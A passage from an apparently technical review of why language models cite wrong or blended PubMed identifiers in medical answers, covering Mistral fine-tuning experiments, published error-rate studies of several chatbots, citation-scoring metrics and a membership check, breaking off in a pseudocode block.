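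This would explain why tuned v0.1 was good at finding relevant abstracts but bad at copying their PMIDs. It would also fit the team's impression that the model mixed information from several abstracts. The main evidence against it is that untuned v0.1, which had the same window, had no higher an error rate per reference than untuned v0.2. But untuned v0.1 cited anything in only 42% of its answers, and these may have been the ones with short inputs or with the relevant abstract near the end. Version 0.2 can also process longer texts and has a different setting for encoding position, so either of those changes could be responsible instead of the window.

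If the window explanation is right, the wrong PMIDs should mostly belong to abstracts more than 4,096 tokens back. Running tuned v0.1 again on the same questions and measuring the distance for each error would test this. A stricter test would move the cited abstract from the start of the input to the end and change nothing else. If the errors disappear, distance is the cause. The window is responsible for that effect if removing it, with the abstract still at the start, also makes the errors disappear.

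### The repetition penalty

The team set the tuned models' repetition penalty to 1.1. In the usual implementation, the software divides a token's positive score by the penalty if the token has already occurred in the input or the answer, so a score of 22 becomes 20.

The penalty could easily cause near misses in a model that groups digits in threes. Suppose the correct next group is 129, with a score of 22, and the next highest is 128, with a score of 21. Because 129 occurs in the input, the penalty lowers its score to 20. If 128 does not occur there, it keeps its score of 21 and now ranks first. Guo and colleagues turned the penalty off for Qwen3.5 in their copying tests by setting it to 1.

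Mistral splits numbers into single digits, which gives it some protection. Ten abstracts with their PMIDs are almost certain to contain every digit from 0 to 9, so the repetition penalty lowers the scores of all ten digits by the same factor and keeps them in the same order. It narrows the gaps between them by about 9%, which makes a slip only slightly more likely, and only when the model samples at random. The effect would be larger if the team's software counted only the tokens in the answer. Digits that had not yet appeared would then have an advantage, and the model would be more likely to miscopy the repeated 5s in a PMID such as 19055653 in the first citation or two.

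The penalty could explain why the errors persist across temperatures and why v0.1's error rate rose, but not why v0.2's fell. It could still have done more harm in v0.1 if that model's scores for the right and wrong digits were already close. This explanation is the easiest to test, since it only requires rerunning the tuned models with the penalty at 1.0. If v0.1's error rate stays near 2%, the penalty is not an important cause.

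### PMIDs remembered from training

Reference lists and database pages on the web contain many PMIDs, and Mistral-7B probably processed many of them in its original training. Fine-tuning added more, with ten in the input of each training example. A model trained on many numbers starting with "1905" may give extra weight to the digits that usually came next. If the correct digit and a wrong one are almost equally likely, this extra weight could lead the model to output the wrong one.

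The errors suggest that memorization is not the main cause. If the model had memorized the PMID of the article it was citing, it would print the correct number. If it had memorized a different article's PMID, most of the digits would usually be wrong, but the hallucinated identifiers differed from the real ones by only one or two digits. Vague familiarity with common digit sequences could still play a part, but it doesn't obviously explain why tuned v0.1 is so much worse than tuned v0.2.

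To test whether memory interferes with copying, an experimenter could replace every PMID in the input with an invented eight-digit number. A model that only copies would do as well as before. If memory interferes, some of the model's wrong digits should match the article's real PMID, which would no longer appear in the input.

### Learning the form of a citation

Fine-tuning may also have taught v0.1 where citations go without teaching it to copy them accurately. Training adjusts a model to make the sample answers more probable, token by token. In an answer of 400 tokens with four eight-digit PMIDs, only 32 tokens are PMID digits. A model can therefore imitate the samples closely, putting a plausible number in brackets after each claim, even if it sometimes gets a digit wrong.

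This fits what happened to v0.1. After tuning, it cited abstracts in hundreds of cases where it previously had not. Some of those cases may have been harder, so its higher error rate could partly reflect their difficulty rather than a loss of copying ability.

By contrast, the same examples reduced v0.2's error rate. Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning improved copying, although by very different amounts. Their method was similar to the Mistral team's, but they trained the models directly on exact copying.

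| Model | Keys copied exactly before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2% | 90.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 42.8% | 98.0% |

Ministral-8B had the lowest score before fine-tuning and the highest after it, while Qwen3-4B barely improved. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on strings of two symbols, and it still failed to copy such strings reliably. The effect of fine-tuning on copying depends on the model, since v0.1 got worse but none of the three models in the table did.

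Two causes together fit the Mistral counts better than any single cause. Fine-tuning taught both versions to cite in nearly every answer, from any of the ten abstracts. v0.2 could attend directly to all ten PMIDs, so practice in citing also improved its copying. In v0.1, the earliest PMIDs in a long input fell outside the attention window, and the tuned model cited them anyway. The untuned v0.1 may have avoided most of these errors because it cited so little.

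This explanation is still fitted to four error rates, without repeat training runs. To test it, a team would have to fine-tune each version several times and compare copying accuracy on inputs that fit within 4,096 tokens with accuracy on longer inputs. If the explanation is right, tuned v0.1 should copy about as well as tuned v0.2 on the short inputs and worse only on the long ones. The team could also replace the PMIDs with new random numbers each time a training example is used, so that the model could get the digits right only by copying them. If v0.1 then copied accurately even from long inputs, the errors would be due more to the original training examples than to the window.

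## Wrong identifiers from memory and from web search in current systems

The Mistral models had the right PMIDs in their input but miscopied some of them. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT often starts without a list of PMIDs. When someone asks it for references on shoulder surgery, it gives titles, journals and PMIDs, and the digits may come from its training, from web pages it found, or from both.

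How a PMID can be checked depends on where the model got it. If the model copied it from a fixed retrieved set, a reader can compare it with the ten PMIDs in the model's input. If the model recalled it from training, there is no list, and the only test is to open the PubMed record and see whether it matches the reference. A web search produces a list, but the list is long, changes with every question and includes the PMIDs of many related articles, and users rarely see it.

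### Numbers recalled from training

A model can learn an article's PMID in training only from pages that include the number with the article, and most articles have few such pages. Other parts of a reference are easier to reconstruct. A model can largely infer a trial's title from its subject, and the journal from the field. It could also learn that most articles from early 2024 have eight-digit PMIDs beginning with 38, but that leaves a million possibilities.

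If the model guesses the other six digits, the result has the right length and a plausible beginning. Nearly every number up to the latest one is in use, so the result will usually open a real record, whereas an invented DOI or web address usually won't open anything.

In 2023, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found wrong PMIDs in 93% of the references in medical texts that ChatGPT had written. Seifi and Seyfi (2026) report a more recent test of recall in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*. On March 10, 2026, they turned off browsing in the web versions of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 and told the models to answer from training data only. They asked each model for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care (intensive care for conditions such as strokes and brain injuries) and told it not to fabricate anything.

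Two specialists looked up all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one. DeepSeek-V3 made errors in 23 of its 100 references, including eight to articles that do not exist. GPT-5.3 made errors in 69 and invented 27 of the articles, and Grok-4 made errors in 73 and invented 50. Grok-4 got all ten references right on high pressure inside the skull, but invented nine out of ten on the aftermath of a ruptured brain aneurysm. References from the same session evidently tend to be right or wrong together, so 100 of them provide less information than references from 100 separate questions would. After a correction for this, DeepSeek-V3's lead was still statistically significant, but the difference in fabrication between GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 was not.

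Seifi and Seyfi also recorded which references had a DOI or PMID. Of the 85 invented references, 46 had neither, compared with 56 of the 215 real ones. A missing identifier is therefore a warning sign, but having one is weak reassurance, since about one in five references with an identifier were invented. DeepSeek-V3 supplied identifiers for all eight of its invented references. The paper also lists three invented references whose identifiers resolved correctly, which is puzzling because its rule for a correct identifier requires a real publication with the cited title and authors.

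### ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines

Most people use chatbots with search available. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT with search in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*. Five medical students turned 70 recommendations from American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons guidelines into questions, and each student asked ChatGPT all 70 in February and March 2026. The 350 answers contained 2,736 references. The students compared seven parts of each reference with its PubMed record and counted any difference as an error.

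| Part of the reference | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| PMID | 37.28% |
| Title | 30.70% |
| Pages | 27.49% |
| Volume | 25.58% |
| Journal | 18.90% |
| Authors | 16.23% |
| Year | 7.24% |

The PMID, which can't be worked out from the rest of the reference, was wrong most often, and the year least often. Titles were often wrong, partly because ChatGPT shortened them or merged the titles of similar studies. Only 49.34% of the references were correct in all seven parts, and only 28 of the 350 answers had no reference errors.

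The students classed 195 references, or 7.13%, as fabricated. At least 825 of the other 2,541, nearly a third, had wrong PMIDs. This minimum assumes that every fabricated reference also had a wrong PMID. Wrong PMIDs on references to existing articles were therefore at least four times as common as fabricated references. Some PMIDs were off by one or several digits, and in other cases ChatGPT reported that the PMID was unavailable instead of inventing one. The paper does not give a count for each kind of error.

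Some of the wrong PMIDs opened a different article in the same journal or volume. This could easily happen when only the last digits are wrong, because a publisher that uploads a whole issue at once may get neighbouring PMIDs for its articles. A surgeon who opens the record and sees the expected journal may not notice that the title is different.

ChatGPT could search the web automatically, but the team neither controlled nor recorded when it did. The errors were concentrated in some of the answers: at least a quarter had no wrong PMID, whereas if errors were independent, only about one in 42 answers with eight references would have none. ChatGPT may have searched for some answers and relied on memory for others, but the topics also differed in difficulty, and the data are not enough to separate the two explanations. The grading was also limited because a single student checked each answer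 and nobody repeated the check.

### How a search can attach the wrong number

To search the web, the model writes a query, which software sends to a search engine. The results are added to the model's input as titles, short extracts and sometimes whole pages. The model may search many times before it answers. Because the results contain real titles, the model can copy these instead of inventing its own.

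Web search results do not always contain the right PMID next to each title. A journal's own page may give the DOI but not the PMID, and a news report may give neither. The model then has a real title but has to take the PMID from another page or from memory. A PubMed page gives the article's PMID, but it also links to similar articles and to later papers that cite it, each with its own PMID. After opening several such pages, a model may have dozens of PMIDs for related studies in its input, and it can miscopy any of them, just as it can with a fixed set of retrieved documents.

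A model can also cite the wrong article. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5 returned a complete, coherent reference to a different paper by the same first author, from the same year and on the same disease. In such cases, the title and identifier may match each other. Some mismatches are harmless. A preprint and its published version have different DOIs, and the model that graded the references in that study sometimes wrongly counted them as different papers.

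### Real PMIDs on the wrong references

Shin, Lee and colleagues tested AI models with web search on cardiology in a preprint posted in August 2026, which Yesil Science summarises in *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 270 narrative reviews, which survey the research on a topic in prose. The team compared all 8,050 references with PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. The reviews averaged about 30 references, so a typical GPT-5.5 review would have three or four faulty ones, and a typical review from either of the other models about nine.

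According to Yesil Science, only 0.6% of the errors were pure fabrications, while 77% were misattributions, in which a valid PMID belonged to an entirely different article. If the three models supplied about equal numbers of references, roughly 1,900 references were faulty, including about 1,450 misattributions and 11 fabrications. Nearly one in five of all references would then have had a valid PMID for the wrong article.

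Yesil Science also describes the problem as real papers cited for claims that do not appear in them, but that is a different error, and correcting the PMID would not fix it. When a real article is cited with the wrong PMID, searching for its title finds the correct one.

The summary's conclusion that popular topics are as error-prone as obscure ones is too strong. The team compared topics with different volumes of published research and got a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so there may still be a real difference between topics.

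Shin and colleagues also tested an automated way to catch the errors, using 270 references that experts had already judged. In their method, chain-of-verification, a language model breaks a check into separate questions, answers them one at a time and then gives a verdict. The questions might include whether a reference's PMID opens a record and whether the titles match. The method flagged 60 of the 62 faulty references (96.8% sensitivity) and passed 98.6% of the 208 sound ones (its specificity), which corresponds to about three false alarms.

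The checker caught every misattribution and fabrication in the test set, and the two faults it missed were of other kinds. Because the set had only 62 faulty references, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 89%. If the measured rates held for GPT-5.5's output, the checker would flag about 124 of every 1,000 references, including about 13 false alarms, and would miss about four faulty ones. All the test references came from cardiology, and results may differ in other specialties.

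### Web addresses that never existed

Models with web search also make up web addresses, even though they could copy them from the search results. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the addresses that ten models and agents cited when answering a set of research questions. If an address failed to load, they checked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy, which meant the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it didn't. This method can misclassify a real address as hallucinated if the archive never saved the page.

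The share of hallucinated addresses ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of only 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect its design to confirm this. For four other OpenAI models, every address that failed to load was also missing from the archive, which suggests that those addresses did not come from search results.

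In a second test, on questions from 32 fields, the models did poorly in medicine. Among the web addresses they cited for health and medical questions, 17.4% failed to load for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include real pages that have since moved or been removed, so they do not measure how often the models invented an address.

Rao and colleagues then let models test addresses with a small program, urlhealth, and replace the ones that failed. The share of failing addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to under 1% for the other two models. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, ran urlhealth but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

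This kind of check catches few wrong PMIDs. A PubMed record's URL is a fixed prefix followed by the PMID, so a wrong number usually leads to a page that loads normally. urlhealth would have passed most of the misattributed references in the cardiology reviews if the models had given them as PubMed links.

A similar weakness affects the repair step in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (Shi and colleagues, 2026), which compares six AI systems that write medical research papers. The systems' rates of hallucinated references ranged from 2.9% to 36.8%, and the repair step raised the best system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected that the replacement references only had to exist in PubMed or in Crossref, a registry of DOIs, and might have nothing to do with the claims they were cited for.

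*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions and checked whether the papers their working identifiers led to supported the claims. Two models judged this from the papers' titles and abstracts. GLM-5.1 found that 15.9% of the papers did not support the claim, and Claude Opus 4.7 found that 10.6% did not. These percentages do not separate cases where an agent wrote the wrong identifier for a suitable paper from cases where it correctly identified an unsuitable one.

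### Chat tools compared with PubMed

*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, October 2026) reports on answers collected in August and September 2024, so it describes much older models. Thirteen librarians asked six chat tools for articles on low-bacteria diets and on teach-back, in which patients explain their care instructions in their own words before they leave hospital. The librarians looked for each cited article in PubMed, in the journal and on the web, and could not find 125 of the 177 citations from ChatGPT, 97 of 153 from Gemini, 84 of 202 from Copilot or 37 of 138 from Claude.

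Perplexity, an AI search engine, and OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, did far better. Perplexity had ten untraceable citations out of 334, and OpenEvidence had none. A plain PubMed search also returned only real articles, though many were irrelevant. The librarians looked through 3.26 PubMed results for each relevant article, compared with 1.09 from Perplexity and one from OpenEvidence. They still preferred PubMed for thorough searches, partly because the chat tools gave few articles and different users got different ones.

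OpenEvidence did equally well in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a July 2026 study of questions about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Reviewers verified all 47 of its citations, whereas DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40, but 34 of those were general mentions of guidelines that named nothing specific to look up. As with untuned Mistral v0.1, the error count was low partly because few of the references could have been wrong.

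### Which figures can be compared

A real article with another article's PMID is an error in some of these studies and a success in others.

| Study | Web search | What the main figure counts | Would a real article with another article's PMID count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seifi and Seyfi | Off | Errors in the bibliographic details, including invented articles | No, the identifier had a separate score |
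| Bernstein and colleagues | Available, use not recorded | Differences from PubMed in seven parts | Yes, as a PMID error |
| Shin and colleagues, as summarised by Yesil Science | On | References with any problem | Yes, as a misattribution |
| Rao and colleagues | On | Addresses that do not load and have no archived copy | No, as long as the page loads |
| Ettien and colleagues | Varied by tool | Articles that librarians could not find | No |

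Comparisons between models are safest within a single study. GPT-5.5 had far fewer faulty references than Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same kind of task, but each model was tested with its search tool, so the difference may not be due to the models alone.

The fabrication figures from different studies are much harder to compare. The 7.13% for ChatGPT-5 is a share of all references, while the 0.6% in the cardiology reviews is a share of the errors, or roughly 0.14% of all references. The studies also define fabrication differently. Bernstein and colleagues counted a study as fabricated if PubMed did not index it, even if it existed elsewhere.

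Even the same product can give very different results. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a July 2026 study in cardiology, ChatGPT-5 fabricated no references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists it fabricated ten references (17%), all after the eleventh place. In the orthopaedic study, where half of the answers had eight references or fewer, 7.13% of the references were fabricated. List length cannot explain that difference, but the subject, the prompts or the use of search might.

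These rates also do not show that recent chatbots copy identifiers less accurately than Mistral-7B. The chatbots had to find both the articles and their PMIDs, and their graders counted every kind of wrong PMID, whereas the Mistral count excluded swapped identifiers.

Fabrication was most common with search off and rarest with search on, as expected if real titles in the input leave the model less to invent. But the models and specialties also differed between these conditions. Isolating the effect of search would require asking one model the same questions with search on and off. Saving every page the model opened would also help trace the source of each wrong PMID. A wrong PMID that appears on one of those pages next to a different title is probably a pairing error, and one that differs by a digit or two from the correct PMID on the page is probably a copying error. If the number resembles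 nothing on the pages, the model most likely produced it from memory.

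## Blended content and the correct citation of one source

An answer can give the correct PMID and still misreport the evidence. The PMID only identifies the article, so a doctor has to check that the article contains the whole claim.

A citation of one source is correct when the identifier is right, the article it identifies supports the whole claim on its own, and nothing in the claim comes from elsewhere. Many useful sentences draw on more than one article. Such a sentence is a *legitimate synthesis* when each part of it is supported by a source cited for that part. A comparison also counts as a part, so "the two trials disagree" needs support from both trials together. In a blended claim, at least one part lacks such support. Typically, the claim attaches one study's finding to the patients, dose or outcome of another.

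### Two studies of exercise in pregnancy

The question about exercise and pre-eclampsia in the Mistral experiments is the title, minus its subtitle, of a Danish study (PMID 19055653). For *Does leisure time physical activity in early pregnancy protect against pre-eclampsia?*, Østerdal, Strøm and colleagues (2009) interviewed 85,139 pregnant women by telephone and divided them into seven groups by weekly exercise. In the two most active groups, which exercised for 270 minutes or more a week, the odds of severe pre-eclampsia were 1.65 and 1.78 times those of women who did not exercise, and both differences were statistically significant. Smaller amounts of exercise had no significant association with pre-eclampsia.

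PMID 15466498 belongs to the New Haven study, *Work, leisure-time physical activity, and risk of preeclampsia and gestational hypertension* (Saftlas, Logsden-Sackett and colleagues, 2004). The study found that women who did any regular exercise, regardless of how much energy it used, had 0.66 times the odds of pre-eclampsia. Only 44 women developed the condition, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 1.22, so the true effect could be a large benefit, no effect or a slight increase in risk.

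An invented example is the sentence "Women who exercised for more than 270 minutes a week in early pregnancy had a lower risk of pre-eclampsia." The threshold comes from the Danish abstract and the benefit from the New Haven one. If the answer cites 19055653, the doctor finds the threshold, but with a higher risk of severe disease above it. If the answer cites 15466498, the doctor finds the lower risk, but no time threshold. Both PMIDs are real and were in the model's input, but neither is correct for this sentence. Citing both doesn't help, because even together the abstracts show no benefit above 270 minutes.

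The New Haven citation is the more misleading of the two. Women who exercise for 300 minutes a week do exercise regularly, so a hurried reader might think the sentence follows from the abstract. But 0.66 is an average over all the women who exercised regularly, and the average risk can be lower even if the risk among the most active is higher. The Danish results are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

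A legitimate synthesis attributes each result to the group of women studied: "Danish women who exercised for more than 270 minutes a week had a higher risk of severe pre-eclampsia (19055653), while women around New Haven who took any regular exercise had a lower risk of pre-eclampsia (15466498)." A careful writer would add that the New Haven result could be due to chance. Without that caveat, the sentence is less informative but still doesn't blend the two results.

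### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines two citation scores that a program can compute. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to sources that include more than text. Both scores depend on a judge, here a model trained to decide whether one text entails another. For a sentence *s* that cites a set of sources *C*, the judge's output φ(*C*, *s*) is 1 if the sources, joined into one text, entail *s*, and 0 if they don't.

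Citation recall measures whether the cited sources together support the sentence:

recall of *s* = 1 if *C* contains at least one source and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0

The recall of an answer is the average over its sentences.

Citation precision penalises citations that contribute nothing. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations can do so without it:

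φ({*c*}, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. An answer's precision is the average score of its citations. A redundant source does not lower precision as long as it supports the sentence by itself. Gao and colleagues chose this rule partly because readers may welcome several sources for a critical claim such as medical advice.

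A careful judge would score the pre-eclampsia sentences as follows. The Amsterdam study in the fourth row (PMID 19916877) found no association between exercise and pre-eclampsia.

| Sentence | Sources cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Danish finding alone | Danish | 1 | 1 |
| The synthesis | Danish, New Haven | 1 | 1, 1 |
| The synthesis | Danish | 0 | 0 |
| The synthesis | Danish, New Haven, Amsterdam | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
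| The synthesis, with its two PMIDs exchanged | New Haven, Danish | 1 | 1, 1 |
| The blended sentence | Either or both | 0 | 0 for each |

The synthesis with a missing PMID receives the same zero scores as the blended sentence, although half of it is supported and adding the missing citation would repair it, while the blended sentence needs rewriting. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their precision score overlooks partial support, so a developer can't determine from a low score alone which repair to make.

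The row with exchanged PMIDs is more worrying. A doctor who follows the citation after the Danish finding reaches the New Haven study, and vice versa, yet the sentence receives a full score. The scores treat a sentence as a unit and pool its sources, so the order of the citations makes no difference. Scoring each half of the sentence with its own citation would reveal the exchange.

The zeros in the last row also depend on the judge. A judge that made the same mistake as the hurried reader would accept the New Haven abstract as support for the blended sentence and give the sentence a perfect score.

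### What the models wrote

Bašaragin and colleagues print all five models' answers to the pre-eclampsia question. These answers don't fit well with the team's impression that tuned v0.1 tended to mix abstracts and tuned v0.2 did not.

The answer from tuned v0.1 cites three studies with the same PMIDs that GPT-4 Turbo gave for them, and its sentence on the Danish study cites one source correctly. Its sentence on the New Haven study contradicts itself by stating that women who exercised regularly had a lower risk of pre-eclampsia, but also that there was "no indication of a protective effect" of leisure-time exercise, workplace activity or unemployment. The quoted phrase comes from the New Haven abstract, where it refers to gestational hypertension, a separate outcome that involves high blood pressure in pregnancy. The model left out the change of outcome, which made two compatible results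 look contradictory.

The mixed content here all comes from one abstract, and the PMID is correct. A reviewer could easily mistake this for mixing between abstracts, because the previous sentence describes the Amsterdam study, which did find no association with pre-eclampsia.

One sentence from Tuned v0.2 is a good example of legitimate synthesis. It contrasts the New Haven result with the Amsterdam result and cites both PMIDs at the end, in the same order as the findings.

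Later, however, the same answer states twice that women who exercised regularly had less pre-eclampsia and gestational hypertension, and that the risks fell as exercise time rose. The two sentences share 28 consecutive words, but the first cites 2592903 and the second cites 26910608. The finding matches an older study by Marcoux and colleagues, who estimated relative risks of 0.67 for pre-eclampsia and 0.75 for gestational hypertension.

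PMID 26910608 belongs to a study of women in Iowa, *Physical Activity During Pregnancy and Subsequent Risk of Preeclampsia and Gestational Hypertension* (Spracklen, Ryckman and Triche, 2016). The study also found less pre-eclampsia among women who exercised more, but most of its analyses of gestational hypertension showed no effect or the opposite effect. Its abstract therefore supports about half of the sentence that cites it.

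The Iowa study addresses the same question, so its PMID was almost certainly in the model's input. If so, the team's count of hallucinated identifiers would have missed this error. The error may also mislead a doctor more than a wrong digit in a PMID would, because one study's result on gestational hypertension now looks like the result of two.

The other printed answers add little. The answer from untuned v0.2 repeats GPT-4 Turbo's almost word for word and adds a closing sentence. Two models are unlikely to produce such similar answers independently, so the reference answer may have slipped into v0.2's input, or the team may have made a mistake in compiling the appendix. The paper doesn't comment on the similarity.

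On this question, the tuned model with a reputation for blending sources used the right abstract for each study, while the one thought not to blend them attributed a finding to the wrong study. One question is too few to establish how often either model mixed its sources.

### Support and actual use

Two different errors could have produced the repeated finding, and the printed text would be the same in both cases. Tuned v0.2 may have described the older study a second time and printed the wrong PMID, which would be a swapped identifier. Or it may have begun a sentence about the Iowa study and then repeated wording from earlier in its answer, much as a model that copies digits by context can continue with the wrong number.

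*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the system retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A model may produce an answer from its training and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. The paper calls this post-rationalization, and the resulting citation is correct but unfaithful.

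They looked for it in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents. The questions were about general knowledge, and the model received five Wikipedia passages for each. After the model answered, the team took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it without context to a different document, and ran the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if the team had picked that document at random, 57% if the model had rated the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

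The paper's abstract overstates this result by describing it as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, under conditions designed to provoke one. The model may have used the original document and merely cited the altered one as well. The experiment does show that a few matching words can be enough to attract a citation. This is a realistic danger in medicine, because ten abstracts retrieved for one question share much of their vocabulary and so are more like the test's relevant documents than its random ones.

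For a doctor checking a claim, whether the cited source supports the claim matters more than whether the model used that source. If two trials had the same result, either PMID leads to sound evidence, whichever abstract the model drew on. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem in *CITE PRETRAIN*, where they tested models that cite from memory. For short answers, they compared each citation with a single expected document, and they warn that this may underestimate accuracy because another document could also support the answer.

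Which source the model used matters more for finding out why an error occurred. A researcher could remove the older study's abstract from the input and run tuned v0.2 again. If the sentence citing 26910608 then gave the Iowa results correctly, the older study's wording had probably displaced them. If the sentence disappeared, it was more likely a second description of the older study with the wrong PMID. Without such an experiment, nobody can fully verify that a claim comes only from the cited source, because the text alone doesn't show where the model got it.

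### How often medical answers mix their sources

Recent studies of medical and scientific systems measure several related problems, but they give no rate for blended claims.

The largest study is *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025). Eighteen medical experts assessed 800 answers from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both now well behind the leading models. With retrieval, 41% of the passages GPT-4o cited and 43% of those Llama cited were relevant, though most of the statements in their answers were true.

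| Model | True statements among those citing a relevant passage | True statements among those citing an irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.8% | 85.5% |

The truth of a statement is therefore poor evidence that its citation is good, especially with GPT-4o. However, the table doesn't give the share of unsupported statements. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported an essential point of an ideal answer, so an "irrelevant" passage may still have supported a minor point in the sentence that cited it. They also judged whether each statement was true, not whether the cited passage established it, so a blended claim that happened to be true would have passed.

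In *CRAB*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of relevant and irrelevant references for biomedical questions, then scored how well they cited the relevant ones and ignored the rest. On the English questions, GPT-5 scored 66.0 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.0, while the older Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best score, 71.9. These scores measure how well a model chooses sources, and a model can choose badly without blending their content.

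In a follow-up check in the same study, biomedical experts examined whether the text before each citation in Gemini 1.5 Pro's English answers had matching content in the cited reference. The overall score changed only from 71.9 to 72.0, which suggests that this model seldom attached text to the wrong reference. But Zhong and colleagues don't report the number of mismatches. A sentence can also match its reference in most respects and still contain a dose or threshold from another one.

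Experts can overlook such errors. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists and engineers to judge a RAG system's answers about papers they had written. The experts first commented freely and then worked through a list of error types. Three noticed unprompted that an answer had attributed one paper's information to another, and two reported this kind of error when using the list. The number who reported invented citation details, such as author names, dates and DOIs, rose from one without the list to eight with it.

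The papers were about engineering and the model was the older Mixtral-8x7B, so the results are weak evidence of how often current medical systems make these errors. But if authors miss false details in references to their own papers, reviewers reading about other people's research are unlikely to do better without a list. Bašaragin and colleagues don't mention using a list when inspecting the Mistral answers.

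### Mixed text and the cause of a wrong digit

The contrast Bašaragin and colleagues drew between the two tuned models implies that a nearly correct identifier is a copying error when it follows text from a single source, but a sign of a more fundamental problem when it follows text that blends sources.

The evidence for the distinction is weak because Tuned v0.2 had only three wrong identifiers, none of which came with mixed text. Even if half of its wrong identifiers generally came with mixed text, three in a row without it would occur one time in eight.

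Tuned v0.1 produced 79 wrong identifiers, but the paper doesn't compare them with correct ones. Blended text beside a wrong PMID is informative only if it is less common beside a correct one. If a fifth of the model's cited sentences were blended, whether or not the PMID was correct, about 16 of the 79 wrong identifiers would follow blended sentences by coincidence. To rule this out, the team would have needed to inspect a sample of sentences with correct PMIDs as well and report how often blending occurred in each group.

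Text without blended content is also weaker evidence than it seems that a wrong PMID is just a slip. Once a sentence about the Danish cohort contains "first trimester" and "270 minutes", each word helps the model predict the next, so the sentence can stay accurate even if the model's link to the abstract is weak. The digits of a PMID don't help predict each other in this way, so a weak link might cause a wrong digit after an accurate sentence. A still weaker link might cause blended text as well.

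If so, both Mistral models confused sources, and v0.1 did so more often. Its sliding attention window could be the reason, since losing direct access to the earliest abstracts might cause errors in both text and digits. But models also make simple copying errors. In the tests with security keys, the models got characters wrong even though they had only one string to copy and so could not have confused it with another source.

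The wrong digits could help decide between these explanations. Suppose the blended sentence about 270 minutes cites 19055693. This differs from the Danish PMID, 19055653, only in the seventh digit, and the New Haven PMID, 15466498, has a 9 in that position. The stray benefit and the stray digit would then both point to the New Haven abstract. If the sentence cited 19055623 instead, the seventh digit, 2, would match neither study's PMID.

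A single match would prove little because, if the digits were random, a wrong digit would match the digit at the same position in any given PMID about 10% of the time, and in at least one of the nine other PMIDs 61% of the time. The useful comparison is therefore with the PMID of the abstract that supplied the stray content, and the reviewer has to identify that abstract before looking at the digits.

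An experimenter could improve the test by replacing the PMIDs in the input with ten invented numbers, no two of which share a digit in the same position. Each wrong digit would then match the number of exactly one other article at that position. If the wrong digits were random, they would match the source of the stray content one time in nine, or four to five times in 40 blended sentences with one wrong digit each. Twenty matches would be strong evidence that the same confusion had caused both errors.

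The invented numbers would also remove one cause of near misses, because no two of them could begin alike. The model might then make fewer errors, in which case the experimenter would need more questions to collect enough of them. Clean sentences with a wrong digit would be worth including. If those digits pointed mostly to the abstracts closest in subject to the cited one, the model would be confusing sources to some extent even when its text was clean. If they were spread evenly over the other nine abstracts, a simple copying slip would explain them better.

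## Matching cited identifiers against the retrieved articles

A medical question-answering system has a list of the PMIDs it gave the model, so software can find every hallucinated identifier without examining the medical content. This *membership check* compares each PMID in the answer with the retrieved set and reports any that are not there. Bašaragin and colleagues used one to count the 119 wrong identifiers in the Mistral experiments. They ran it afterwards to score the models, but a live service can run it before a doctor gets the answer.

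```
allowed = the PMIDs sent to the model for this question

for each sentence in the answer:
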